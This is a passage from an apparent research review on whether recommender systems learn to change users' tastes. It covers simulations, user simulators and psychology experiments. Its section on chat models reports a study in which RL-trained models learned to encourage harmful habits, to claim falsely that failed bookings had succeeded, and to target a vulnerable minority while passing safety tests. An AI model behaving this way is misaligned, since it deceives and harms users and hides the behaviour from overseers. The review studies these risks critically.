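Their users cannot leave, and even a small chance of leaving can change the result. Suppose each right-wing post might drive the user away for good, while left-wing posts never do. With p = 1.055, a 3% chance of leaving after each right-wing post is enough to make polarising unprofitable. Losses can be much larger than that. Sparr's polarising recommender, for example, lost close to half of its centrists.

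Whether a recommender gains from changing users' opinions depends on both how opinions change and whether the changed users click more. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model in which recommendations made opinions more extreme and extreme opinions raised engagement, so each effect strengthened the other. But in Sparr's simulation, extremists clicked on matching posts no more often than moderates did.

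Krueger and colleagues varied the parameters of their simulation. Their finding that population-based training increases drift held qualitatively across the settings they tried, as long as the types of user were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests (α₁ greater than α₂). They suspect that rapid changes of interest force a recommender to keep relearning what people like, which leaves less chance for selection to favor drift. They caution that the two rates work through different mechanisms and are not directly comparable. Still, the second condition limits the result to platforms where people come and go faster than their tastes change.

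### Recent simulations of feedback loops

Newer work shows that how researchers compare their simulated users can matter as much as the rule for changing tastes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates shoppers based on real Amazon purchase histories. The shoppers sometimes pick from a recommended list and otherwise choose for themselves, and the recommender is regularly retrained on their purchases. This feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more varied but concentrated all shoppers' combined purchases on fewer items.

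A few months later, the same group partly reversed the first finding. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added listening records from the music service Last.fm and ran eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But when the researchers tracked each user over time, individual variety fell month after month, whichever algorithm was used and however often the user followed its recommendations. They call the earlier appearance of growing variety illusory.

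The choice of data and algorithm also made a large difference. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally purchases are spread across items, here from 0 (all items sell equally) towards 1 (a few items account for all sales). On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the coefficient for total purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm the changes were much smaller.

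The decline in individual variety probably results more from how the simulated users were designed than from the recommenders. It appeared at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. When these users choose for themselves, they draw 40% of their options from the items they have bought or played most and another 40% from the items most popular with everyone. Users who keep returning to their old favourites will concentrate on them with or without a recommender. The study is also only indirectly about taste, since its users have no hidden preferences for a recommender to change. Its recommenders try to predict choices and don't plan ahead.

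### Are the results built in?

The obvious objection to the main experiments is that their designers' assumptions determined the results. Each group of researchers wrote rules under which the recommender would benefit from changing users, so a critic can fairly ask what anyone learned by running the programs.

The usual reply is that the experiments are existence proofs. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they set out to test whether a recommender would tamper with its users if polarisation were possible, not to model polarisation in detail. They did not program manipulation or reward it directly, but ordinary training led their recommender to provoke simulated users first and please them later. This shows that a system rewarded only for clicks could learn to change people's opinions.

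The experiments differ in how much training the recommender reveals beyond what could be calculated from the assumptions. Anyone who accepted the click probabilities and the polarisation factor could have worked out that polarising users increases clicks, and tabular Q-learning is good at finding high-reward strategies in small problems. It is more informative that the learner found this strategy even though the user's opinions were hidden and the gain was modest. Carroll and colleagues' result shows less about whether a recommender can discover such a strategy, because theirs had so much help. Krueger and colleagues built drift into their simulation, but their finding that selecting the most accurate recommenders increased it was the hardest result to foresee.

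However, the reply supports only a conditional claim, that a recommender of this kind can learn to take advantage of people's responses if they respond in this way and this strongly. It doesn't show that people do respond like this. A polarisation factor of 1.02, a small risk that annoyed users would leave, or a tendency to get bored would each have changed what the same learner was rewarded for. The objection that the results are built in is therefore correct about the simulated users but too dismissive of the learning algorithms.

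Trying more values of the same parameters would not settle which simulated users are realistic. Curmei and colleagues suggest choosing rules with support in psychology and looking for predictions on which they disagree. With softmax recommendations, the mere-exposure rule implies that a user's ratings stay fairly steady while the content changes, whereas their surprise rule implies that ratings rise and fall in waves. Records from a working recommender could help tell the two apart, but the researchers did not run that test.

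## Simulated users learned from data or played by language models

Besides helping researchers choose between hand-written rules, records from a working recommender might let a computer learn how tastes change. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 paper, in which they also penalised a recommender for moving its users around a circle of tastes. More recently, researchers have asked language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to play the user. With either method, researchers don't have to write a complete formula for how tastes change, but each method brings its own assumptions.

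### Learning from past choices

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to estimate how a new recommender would affect people's tastes before releasing it. A company has logs of the slates of items each user saw and the item they chose from each slate, but the logs do not contain the users' preferences.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies most language models, to read a user's past slates and choices and produce a belief about the user's next preference. The belief is a probability distribution over the directions on the circle. Since there are no recorded preferences to compare it with, the program combines the belief with a choice model, which the researchers supply, to predict what the user will take from the next slate:

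P(user takes x) = Σ P(x | preference u, slate) · P(u | past slates and choices)

The sum is over all possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the logs. If slates change what people want, the network has to learn that effect to predict well, even though nobody has given it a rule for how preferences change.

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the program uses that policy to select a slate, draws the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the user's history and repeats. Many such runs show how the policy would change people's tastes.

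The penalty for changing users also requires an estimate of what a particular user would want now if they had seen random slates from the start. A second network infers the user's initial preference from their later choices, and a third uses it to predict what they would want now under random slates. This estimate was the least accurate part of the system. The method recovers only the initial preference and loses anything else about the user that affects how their tastes develop.

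### What the logs leave open

The method learns the preference dynamics, but it needs a choice model to start from. Suppose a slate holds equal amounts of two kinds of item, one at 0° and one at 60°, and a user takes the first kind 62% of the time. The user may have a taste at exactly 0° and choose rather randomly (β = 1), or, equally well, have a taste at 23° and choose much more consistently (β = 4). If the user's taste stayed still, more slates would distinguish these explanations. But tastes may move between slates, so a change in the user's choices could mean that their taste has moved or that they have become more consistent.

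Some algorithms estimate both the hidden changes and their link to behaviour. Carroll and colleagues objected that the best-known of these, Baum–Welch, assumes linear changes and a known number of hidden dimensions, and they expected neither assumption to hold for real people. Predicting behaviour alone, without modelling preferences, would avoid the choice model, but it would not distinguish a change of taste from any other change in what people click.

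Even with the right choice model, different beliefs about a user's taste can predict the same choices. With β = 4, a user whose taste is certainly at 30° takes each kind of item half the time from the slate above. The prediction is the same for a user who is equally likely to be at 0° or 60°. Applied to a whole population, the first belief describes moderates and the second describes two opposed camps, but their total clicks on this slate would be identical. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but report that it caused no trouble in their experiment. They had restricted the network to beliefs made of a few smooth humps, which suited their simulated users. They could confirm that only because they knew these users' true preferences.

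The logs also cover only what earlier recommenders did. In the original two-topic example, a myopic recommender's logs could contain millions of clicks even if it had never shown topic B. A model in which people come to like B as they see more of it would fit those logs as well as one in which they never do, but the two would lead to opposite conclusions about whether a recommender that plans ahead would change its users. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies' logs come from many different policies and so cover more cases.

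### A test on simulated logs

The logs in Carroll and colleagues' experiment also came from simulated users, the ones described earlier who adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can recover a rule that the researchers wrote themselves. They generated 10,000 sessions of ten steps, used 7,500 for training and kept the rest for testing. In half the sessions, the recommender picked at random from slates concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time.

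The network predicted the next preference almost as accurately as an exact calculation that used the true rule. It also reproduced the drift of 1,000 users under a random recommender, even though none of the logs came from that recommender. This was a fairly easy test, because half the logs came from a recommender that behaved like the random one most of the time.

A recommender that steers people is likely to push one kind of content for many steps in a row, but the logs contained almost no such runs. If the first policy drew a new slate at every step, the chance that all ten slates in a session lay within 30° of, say, 270° was less than one in ten million. A network can still work out the effect of a long push from single steps, because a simulated user's next taste depends only on their present taste and the latest slate. Real people may respond differently to the tenth video in a row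 on one subject than to the first.

Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a wrong choice model, in which β varied around the circle differently from the users' true β. Moderate errors made the estimates only slightly worse, and larger errors did more damage. Errors in the choice model also made the network worse at predicting choices. A company could measure this, so it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best. However, the test changed only the values of β and left the form of the choice model correct. Prediction accuracy also cannot distinguish between two explanations that fit the choices equally well.

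Finally, the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model and tested them on the original simulated users. The table compares these recommenders with the ones trained directly on those users. The combined score adds up how well the items suited users' actual, initial and natural preferences. Each estimate is the learned model's prediction for the finished recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Estimated engagement | Combined score | Estimated combined score |
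|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the users, with penalty | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender was trained on the learned model: the combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The estimates also ranked the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues take this as initial evidence that a company could use such estimates without observing anyone's preferences.

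The estimates were least accurate for the policies that changed users most, and they made those policies look less harmful than they were. The learned model gave the unpenalised recommender trained on it a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It predicted that the items would suit users' natural preferences slightly (1.48), but they actually went against those preferences (−1.83). It also missed most of the engagement a recommender could gain by steering users. Among the recommenders trained directly on the users, the true difference in engagement between the unpenalised and the penalised one was 2.21, but the estimated difference was only 0.16. A company with only the estimates would have flagged the right policy but badly underestimated the problem.

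### Users played by language models

A language model can play a user without any equations. The researcher gives it a description of a person, a record of what that person has bought or watched, and a list of recommendations, and asks what the person would do next. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on recommenders that involve language-model agents. It covers about 30 papers from 2024 and about 90 from 2025, and the share concerned with simulated users rose from 13.3% to 24.7%. It lists as unresolved how to calibrate simulated users so that they behave like real people.

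Many of these simulated users cannot change their tastes. Wanyan, Hettiachchi and Ma (2025) observe in *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* that most existing simulators give the language model a fixed profile. Their own system updates the profile as the user interacts with items, which brought simulated behaviour closer to real behaviour. *Diagnostic-Guided Dynamic Profile Optimization for LLM-based User Simulators in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that researchers have mostly tested simulators in a static mode.

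### Fifteen rounds of simulated shopping

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments with changeable profiles. It examines whether a new type of recommender worsens "information cocoons", feeds that become narrower as a recommender learns from choices it has itself influenced. Conventional recommenders score each item separately, while generative ones describe each item by a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produce a recommendation code by code, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word.

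The researchers built about 4,900 simulated shoppers from Amazon reviews of office products and about 19,400 from reviews of toys and games. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote a psychological profile of each shopper based on their past purchases. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every shopper five items, the language model chose one as that shopper, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the records with the new choices added. Every five cycles, the language model reviewed each shopper's history and rewrote the profile, using the original as an anchor.

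Yang and colleagues used several measures of how narrow the feeds became. One is the overlap between two shoppers' lists, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items across both lists. Two lists of five items score 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. Another is the Gini coefficient, which rises towards 1 as recommendations concentrate on a few items. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are the conventional recommenders in the table, and TIGER and OneRec are the generative ones.

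| Recommender | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

The variety of product categories on each shopper's list fell in almost every case. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow feeds less than conventional ones. The evidence is clear for office products but less so for toys, where OneRec's lists overlapped most by the end and both generative recommenders concentrated on a few items from the beginning. The generative systems also narrowed internally. For office products, TIGER's ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last.

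All these figures measure what the recommenders showed before the shoppers chose anything, not the shoppers' tastes. A feed can narrow even when tastes stay the same, because the recommender's estimates of those tastes become more certain. A comparison with shoppers whose profiles never changed would help to separate this effect from a change in taste. The recommenders also learned only to predict the next purchase, so their training gave them no incentive to plan a change in anyone's taste.

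This simulation also has a rule for how tastes change, set by the instructions for rewriting profiles and by whatever the language model has learned about how people change. For example, anchoring each profile to the original resembles the rule under which tastes return to a baseline. The language model's influence also grew with every cycle. The average shopper began with about ten real purchases and had added 15 simulated ones by the end, when the recommender was learning mostly from choices that Qwen3-8B had made. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the shoppers against real patterns of interaction, and ran each configuration once. They caution against reading the size of the effects as an estimate of how severe cocoons are in reality.

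### Fatigue and mood as numbers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, went back to explicit rules and combined them with a language model. Their complaint about earlier simulators was that they imitate plausible single actions without representing fatigue, emotion or shifting preferences. PsyBer-Agent, released in October 2026, gives each user three numbers between 0 and 1. They stand for cognitive reserve (C), emotional satisfaction (E) and self-congruence (S), meaning how well the items fit the user's image of themselves. After each item, the numbers change as follows:

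C(new) = C + 0.35(A − F)

E(new) = E + 0.35(E* − E)

S(new) = S + 0.35(S* − S)

The program keeps all three between 0 and 1. A is the item's attractiveness, which depends partly on its novelty. F is fatigue, which depends on how demanding the item is and how much similar material the user has just seen. E* and S* are targets computed from the item, using properties such as how well it suits the user and how popular it is. If A is 0.3 and F is 0.5 at every step, a user's cognitive reserve falls by 0.07 per step, so a reserve that starts at 0.5 reaches 0 in eight steps. If the user's emotional satisfaction starts at 0.5 and the target is 0.9, it rises to 0.64 after one step and 0.73 after two.

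These quantities are closer to tiredness and mood than to taste. The user's tastes come mainly from a persona, which the program builds from interactions before the simulated period, and from a memory of recent items. A recommender that exhausted such users would change their state but would not necessarily give them a new interest. Zhang and colleagues set the rules themselves, guided by psychological research, and describe the rules' exact forms as computational choices that psychology does not dictate.

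Zhang and colleagues calibrated the simulator against logs of real clicks. The program runs a real user's clicks through the three equations to calculate the states the user would have been in if the equations were true. It then matches those states with the ones that arise in simulation, and trains a small model to act in each simulated state as the real user did in a similar one. Because both sets of states come from the equations under test, good agreement between them shows only that the system is consistent with itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not claim that the three numbers measure anything in a person's mind.

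Zhang and colleagues also compared 500 people with 500 simulated users who saw the same slates from one fixed recommender. The people clicked on 30.0% of recommendations and the simulated users on 29.6%. Agreement on individual decisions was much weaker. When several simulators were tested on real users' decisions about film recommendations, PsyBer-Agent predicted 27.5% correctly, compared with 25.4% for the next best. They note that because the comparison with people used only one recommender, it does not show that the simulator could rank different recommenders in a live test.

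### Matching choices and matching changes

Much of the evidence that language-model users are realistic comes from tests of whether they predict a person's next choice. *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on real feedback from eight domains, including films, books and news, and scored them on how often they picked the item that the real person had picked. The training improved the scores considerably. However, most public datasets record what people chose but not what else they saw, so for those datasets the researchers reconstructed a plausible list and inserted the chosen item. The simulated user therefore learns to prefer the real choice to alternatives that the person may never have seen. Even a perfect score would only show that the simulated user matches people's reactions under the recommender in use when the data was collected.

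Logs can also mislead about a new recommender in another way. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes how a profile can wrongly record someone's reaction to the original system as a permanent trait. A person who complained because an assistant was bad is labelled "dissatisfied", and their simulated version keeps complaining however good the next assistant is. The paper concerns assistants that carry out tasks, but the same could happen with a recommender. Someone who skipped most videos in a poor feed might be recorded as hard to please.

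Simulated users may also fail to follow their own descriptions. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines a trait that should affect only how long a user keeps browsing. In simulation, it also affected what the user liked, which distorted satisfaction scores. A researcher who compared tastes before and after a long session could mistake this effect for the recommender's influence.

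*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of transfer to different policies. Its simulator, ContextSim, gives each user a daily schedule, with places, goals and a budget, so that the language model has information about when and why the user is looking for something. The researchers replayed 55 past experiments in which a food platform had tried different recommendation strategies on real customers. They simulated each customer using data from before the experiment, then compared how many pages the simulated and real customers visited. ContextSim's results matched the real ones more closely than the rival simulators' results did.

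Bougie and colleagues then used ContextSim to choose settings for a working recommender. After release, the average share of items that users viewed rose from 0.521 to 0.589, compared with 0.535 for settings chosen by a conventional accuracy measure. Average satisfaction rose from 3.82 to 4.24. These results go well beyond matching choices in old logs, because they measure what people did under recommenders that were new to them. But they cover only engagement and satisfaction, so we can't tell from them whether the new settings served people's existing tastes or changed them. The researchers say the simulated contexts may miss abrupt shifts in preference.

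| Simulated users | Compared with real people on | Tested against real results from different recommenders? | Changes in taste checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Nothing | No | Yes, but only in simulated users |
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Click rates and individual choices | No | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Individual choices | No | No |
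| Bougie and colleagues | Ratings, shopping actions and pages visited | Yes, for engagement | No |

None of these simulators has passed the most important test for this question, which is predicting how real people's tastes will differ after using two different recommenders. The test would need a measure of taste other than clicks on the feed, such as a survey or what people choose when no recommender is involved.

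A simulator that predicts engagement accurately is also well suited to training a recommender to maximise engagement. Bougie and colleagues warn that people could misuse detailed simulations of daily life to manipulate behaviour. If the simulated users are realistic enough, a recommender rewarded only for engagement might learn such manipulation without anyone intending it.

### Chat models that learn whom to manipulate

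In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used RL to train chat models, rather than recommenders, to earn approval from users played by language models. Micah Carroll, who led the work on the circle of tastes, was one of the two lead authors. Companies have an interest in doing this kind of training with real users, whose ratings are free to collect.

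The main chat model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its makers had trained to behave safely. A language model also played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the program collected conversations, picked out those with the best and worst ratings, and adjusted the chat model to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely. The researchers used four situations:

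- Users with a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling, talk to the model as to a therapist.
- Users ask the model to book something, and the booking tool fails out of their sight.
- Users wonder whether to try something risky for the first time.
- Users ask about politics in a way that reveals their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged the habits, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions. The situation involving a risky activity comes closest to user tampering. The model learned to leave out the activity's drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it, and users who had tried it gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model thus earned a later reward by influencing what users did, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did by influencing users' opinions.

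At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in the therapy conversations give good ratings to good advice. When only 2% of users still rewarded encouragement of their habits, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while treating the other 98% properly. This won it approval from both groups, which it could not have done by encouraging everyone or by giving everyone good advice.

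In the recommender experiments, manipulation worked on a large share of the users. This result shows that a system that can tell users apart can learn to manipulate a vulnerable few, even when the typical user is not easy to manipulate. Population averages would hide this behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

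Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the behaviour, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the chat model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

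The results depend on what the researchers assumed about users. They wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies, and described those users as gullible or overdependent in background information given to the chat model, though the model also learned to target them without that description. They also arranged for everyone who tried the risky activity to have a good experience, which they call unrealistic. They argue that a very small minority of such users is enough to produce the harmful behaviour, so a reader need only accept that a few real people give feedback like this. That is a much weaker assumption than the ones behind the recommender simulations, and it is easy to believe that some people reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

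However, the experiment does not show a lasting change in what users want. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" better suited deeper changes, such as changes in preferences or values. Most of the simulated users already had the weakness that the model exploited. The conversations were also short, with rewards over only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a system would gradually change someone's tastes to gain a later reward.

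Nobody appears to have repeated the study with real users, which Williams and colleagues thought would be costly and ethically difficult. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues ran a related experiment in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (September 2026). They trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback based on Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. One model in each pair had an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the reverse. After training, the paired models gave different answers to 12% to 41% of unseen questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a smaller experiment, training both models on feedback from the whole population cut the difference from 32% to 4%.

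Here the models moved towards their users. Törnberg and colleagues also draw on an experiment with real people, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Together, these findings suggest that a system can end up with an audience that is easy to please without changing anyone's mind, because people pick the system that suits them and it then adapts to them. Similarly, in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, some types of reader became more loyal and took over the audience. But the training experiments could not show whether the models would in turn have changed their users' views, because the opinions behind the simulated feedback came from fixed survey answers.

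## Do people's tastes respond as the simulations assume?

Most of the rules that simulated users follow have some basis in psychology or political science, and experiments on people can test them. But these experiments usually measured something narrower than taste, such as how people rated a picture seconds after seeing it. A recommender that plans ahead can benefit from an effect only if the effect changes what people choose and lasts long enough to gain more clicks than were lost in producing it.

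### Republicans and Democrats on Twitter

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their polarisation experiment as an attempt to replicate a known cause of opinion shift among social media users. The evidence for that cause comes mainly from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017, Bail and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random group in each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The Republicans' account retweeted 24 messages a day from liberal politicians, commentators and organisations, and the Democrats' account did the same with conservative ones.

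Each person answered ten policy questions before and after, and their answers were used to place them on a seven-point scale. The table shows the estimated effect of the account, where positive numbers mean a move in the conservative direction.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to receive the offer | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Those who followed the account all month | +0.19 | −0.04 |
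| Those who answered some weekly questions about its posts correctly | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Those who answered all of them correctly | +0.60 | −0.14 |

Republicans moved away from the views they were reading. Democrats did too, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. The four rows are not separate findings, because the method attributes the whole effect to the people who complied, so the estimate grows as the definition of compliance gets stricter. The 0.60 estimate is based on 53 Republicans.

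The simulation polarises both sides equally, and far more strongly than the experiment did. Ten opposing posts raise a simulated partisan's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by 71% on average, while a month of about 720 messages moved real Republicans 0.12 points on a scale six points long. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because one measures clicks and the other policy views, and because many participants must have missed most of the messages. But even a factor of 1.0025 per post, the smallest that made polarising worthwhile in a session of 300 posts, would multiply a click probability by six if it compounded over 720 messages. The experiment supports the direction of the rule for one party, but gives no reason to choose a factor as large as 1.055 per post.

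Bail and colleagues could not identify why Republicans reacted as they did. Seeing more political content of any kind might have had the same effect. Republicans might also have been reacting against elites, since the account retweeted prominent people rather than ordinary liberals. The final survey came at the end of the month, so the study did not measure whether the shift lasted.

### Later experiments on opposing news

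*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) describes a much larger experiment on Facebook. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 Americans and offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, up to four conservative outlets, or none. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one, without payment. Two months later, 17,635 people completed a second survey, which showed no detectable effect of the outlets' politics on their opinions.

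Feelings towards the parties did change slightly. People offered opposing outlets had a smaller gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other one than people offered outlets from their own side. The gap was 0.58 degrees smaller on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.96 degrees smaller among those who subscribed because of the offer.

Reading habits changed more than either. People visited the websites of the outlets they had been offered, including those with opposing politics. Over the first two weeks, the difference in political slant between the two groups' online news was 14% of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives. A feed can evidently change what people click on without changing their opinions, so a recommender trained on clicks might register a change of interest even when a survey finds that opinions are the same.

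Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tried to create conditions in which a backlash should appear. They paid liberals to read six articles on sites such as Breitbart over twelve days, and conservatives to read six on sites such as Mother Jones. They compared 505 of these readers with 279 people who weren't assigned any articles. The readers' views on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Donald Trump's presidency became no more extreme, even among strong partisans. Some readers grew slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them on particular issues, but this effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Six articles are much less exposure than 24 messages a day, so the experiment could have missed an effect that takes longer to develop.

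Two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, tested heavier exposure, using television. In late 2020 they paid more than 300 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, according to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine. These viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week on average. The experiment lasted 30 days, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers.

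The viewers moved towards CNN's account of events rather than reacting against it. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. Broockman and Kalla attribute this to each network leaving out information that would hurt its own side, so much of the change probably came from learning facts that Fox had not reported. The viewers did not change party. Kalla said that most of them went back to Fox and that many of the effects appeared to have worn off.

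In the newest of these experiments, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. None of the four combinations made participants' own positions more extreme, including the opponent who disagreed, which is the case the polarisation rule describes. Some conversations narrowed the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties, most of all when a supposed opponent agreed with them. After at least four weeks, all but one of the measured effects had disappeared. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay civil, whereas a politician's tweet may be uncivil.

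*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* compares the Twitter and Facebook results and notes that the Facebook experiment used news outlets instead of opinion leaders. That may be why only the Twitter experiment produced a backlash. If so, an opposing politician's post might polarise some readers where a news report would not, a difference that Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule does not account for.

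Modellers still build backlash into their models. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) offers its own version of backlash as a possible explanation of the Twitter result, but calls the evidence from field experiments mixed. Its model treats the two sides alike, so it does not explain why only Republicans reacted clearly. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, concludes that models based on backlash need to explain why it occurs, not just cite cases where researchers have observed it.

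### Liking what one sees

The evidence that familiarity increases liking is much stronger. In the first experiment in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020), 100 American adults watched slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting, each shown for one second at a time. They then rated how much they liked each image, from −3 to 3. The average rating was −0.28 for images they had not seen, 0.05 for those they had seen three times and 0.30 for those they had seen nine times.

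The first three showings therefore added about 0.11 each, and the next six about 0.04 each. The mere-exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues also predicts shrinking gains, because each showing moves the user a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling. Three averages are too few to test the rule, but if it is right, they imply a fraction of about a fifth and a ceiling of about 0.4, which is barely above neutral. Repetition helped in the earlier football example only because the football video had a high ceiling.

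Curmei and colleagues cite a larger effect from a 2013 experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield. People repeatedly saw pictures of invented products and rated the attractiveness of their proportions on a seven-point scale. Each extra exposure raised the rating by 0.2 points on average, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. A feed might therefore gain little from repeating an item it advertises as new.

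The other items in the feed may also matter. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. Liking for those characters averaged 0.77 when others in the slideshow appeared only three times, but −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven tested the idea directly. Liking depended on how often an image appeared relative to the others, while the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. The simulated rule ignores other items. Mrkva and Van Boven also report that exposure raises liking more for neutral and pleasant things than for unpleasant ones, which counts against the assumption that people warm to whatever they see, however much they dislike it at first.

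In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) combined 268 estimated curves from 81 articles and found that liking generally rises with repetition and then falls. The pattern held for images but not for sounds. A recommender with such users would do best to repeat an item until liking peaked and then switch to another. The mere-exposure rule cannot produce that behaviour, because under it liking rises toward a ceiling and never falls.

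In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, users become more interested in the top article whether or not they click on it. Real people may become more interested only if they notice it. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) used a visual technique that keeps images out of awareness, and found that exposure increased liking only when people were aware of what they saw. Stafford (2012) tested more than 200 people with unused company logos. Participants preferred logos they had seen before, even when they didn't recognise them, but the preference was stronger for those they did. The two results are compatible, since people can be aware of a logo when they see it and forget it later.

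All these studies measured liking for particular images, and in Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment the ratings came immediately after the slideshow. A recommender rarely shows the same video nine times, so it could change a taste by mere exposure only if seeing ten football clips made a person like an eleventh they had not seen. This is less likely if, as one explanation of the effect holds, repetition makes an image easier to process and people mistake that ease for liking when asked for a rating.

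Krueger and colleagues based their rule on the illusory truth effect, which concerns belief in repeated claims and so is even further removed from taste. People who believe a story may want more like it. For example, someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may look for more evidence of it. But people may also see no reason to reread a claim they already accept.

### Enjoyment that fades

Curmei and colleagues collected several short experiments in which people reported how much they were enjoying something, on a scale of 100 points.

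| What people enjoyed | Period | Fall in enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on an everyday object | 3 days | 4.5 points |
| Pictures from an image search | Six views of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points |
| A song | From 10 seconds to one minute into it | 15 points |
| A painting | Three views of 15 seconds | About 12 points |

These are large changes for such short periods, and songs and pictures are closer than Chinese characters to what platforms recommend. Curmei and colleagues use the studies to support their rule of hedonic adaptation, in which tastes drift back to a baseline whatever the recommender shows. But the experiments fit the boredom rule better, since people lost interest in the particular song or picture. Someone who tires of a song after a minute has not necessarily returned to an older taste, and may want another song by the same band.

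The best-known research on hedonic adaptation concerns happiness rather than taste. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman reported that lottery winners were no happier than a comparison group, although people paralysed in accidents were less happy. A lottery winner whose happiness has returned to normal may still prefer the new house to the old one.

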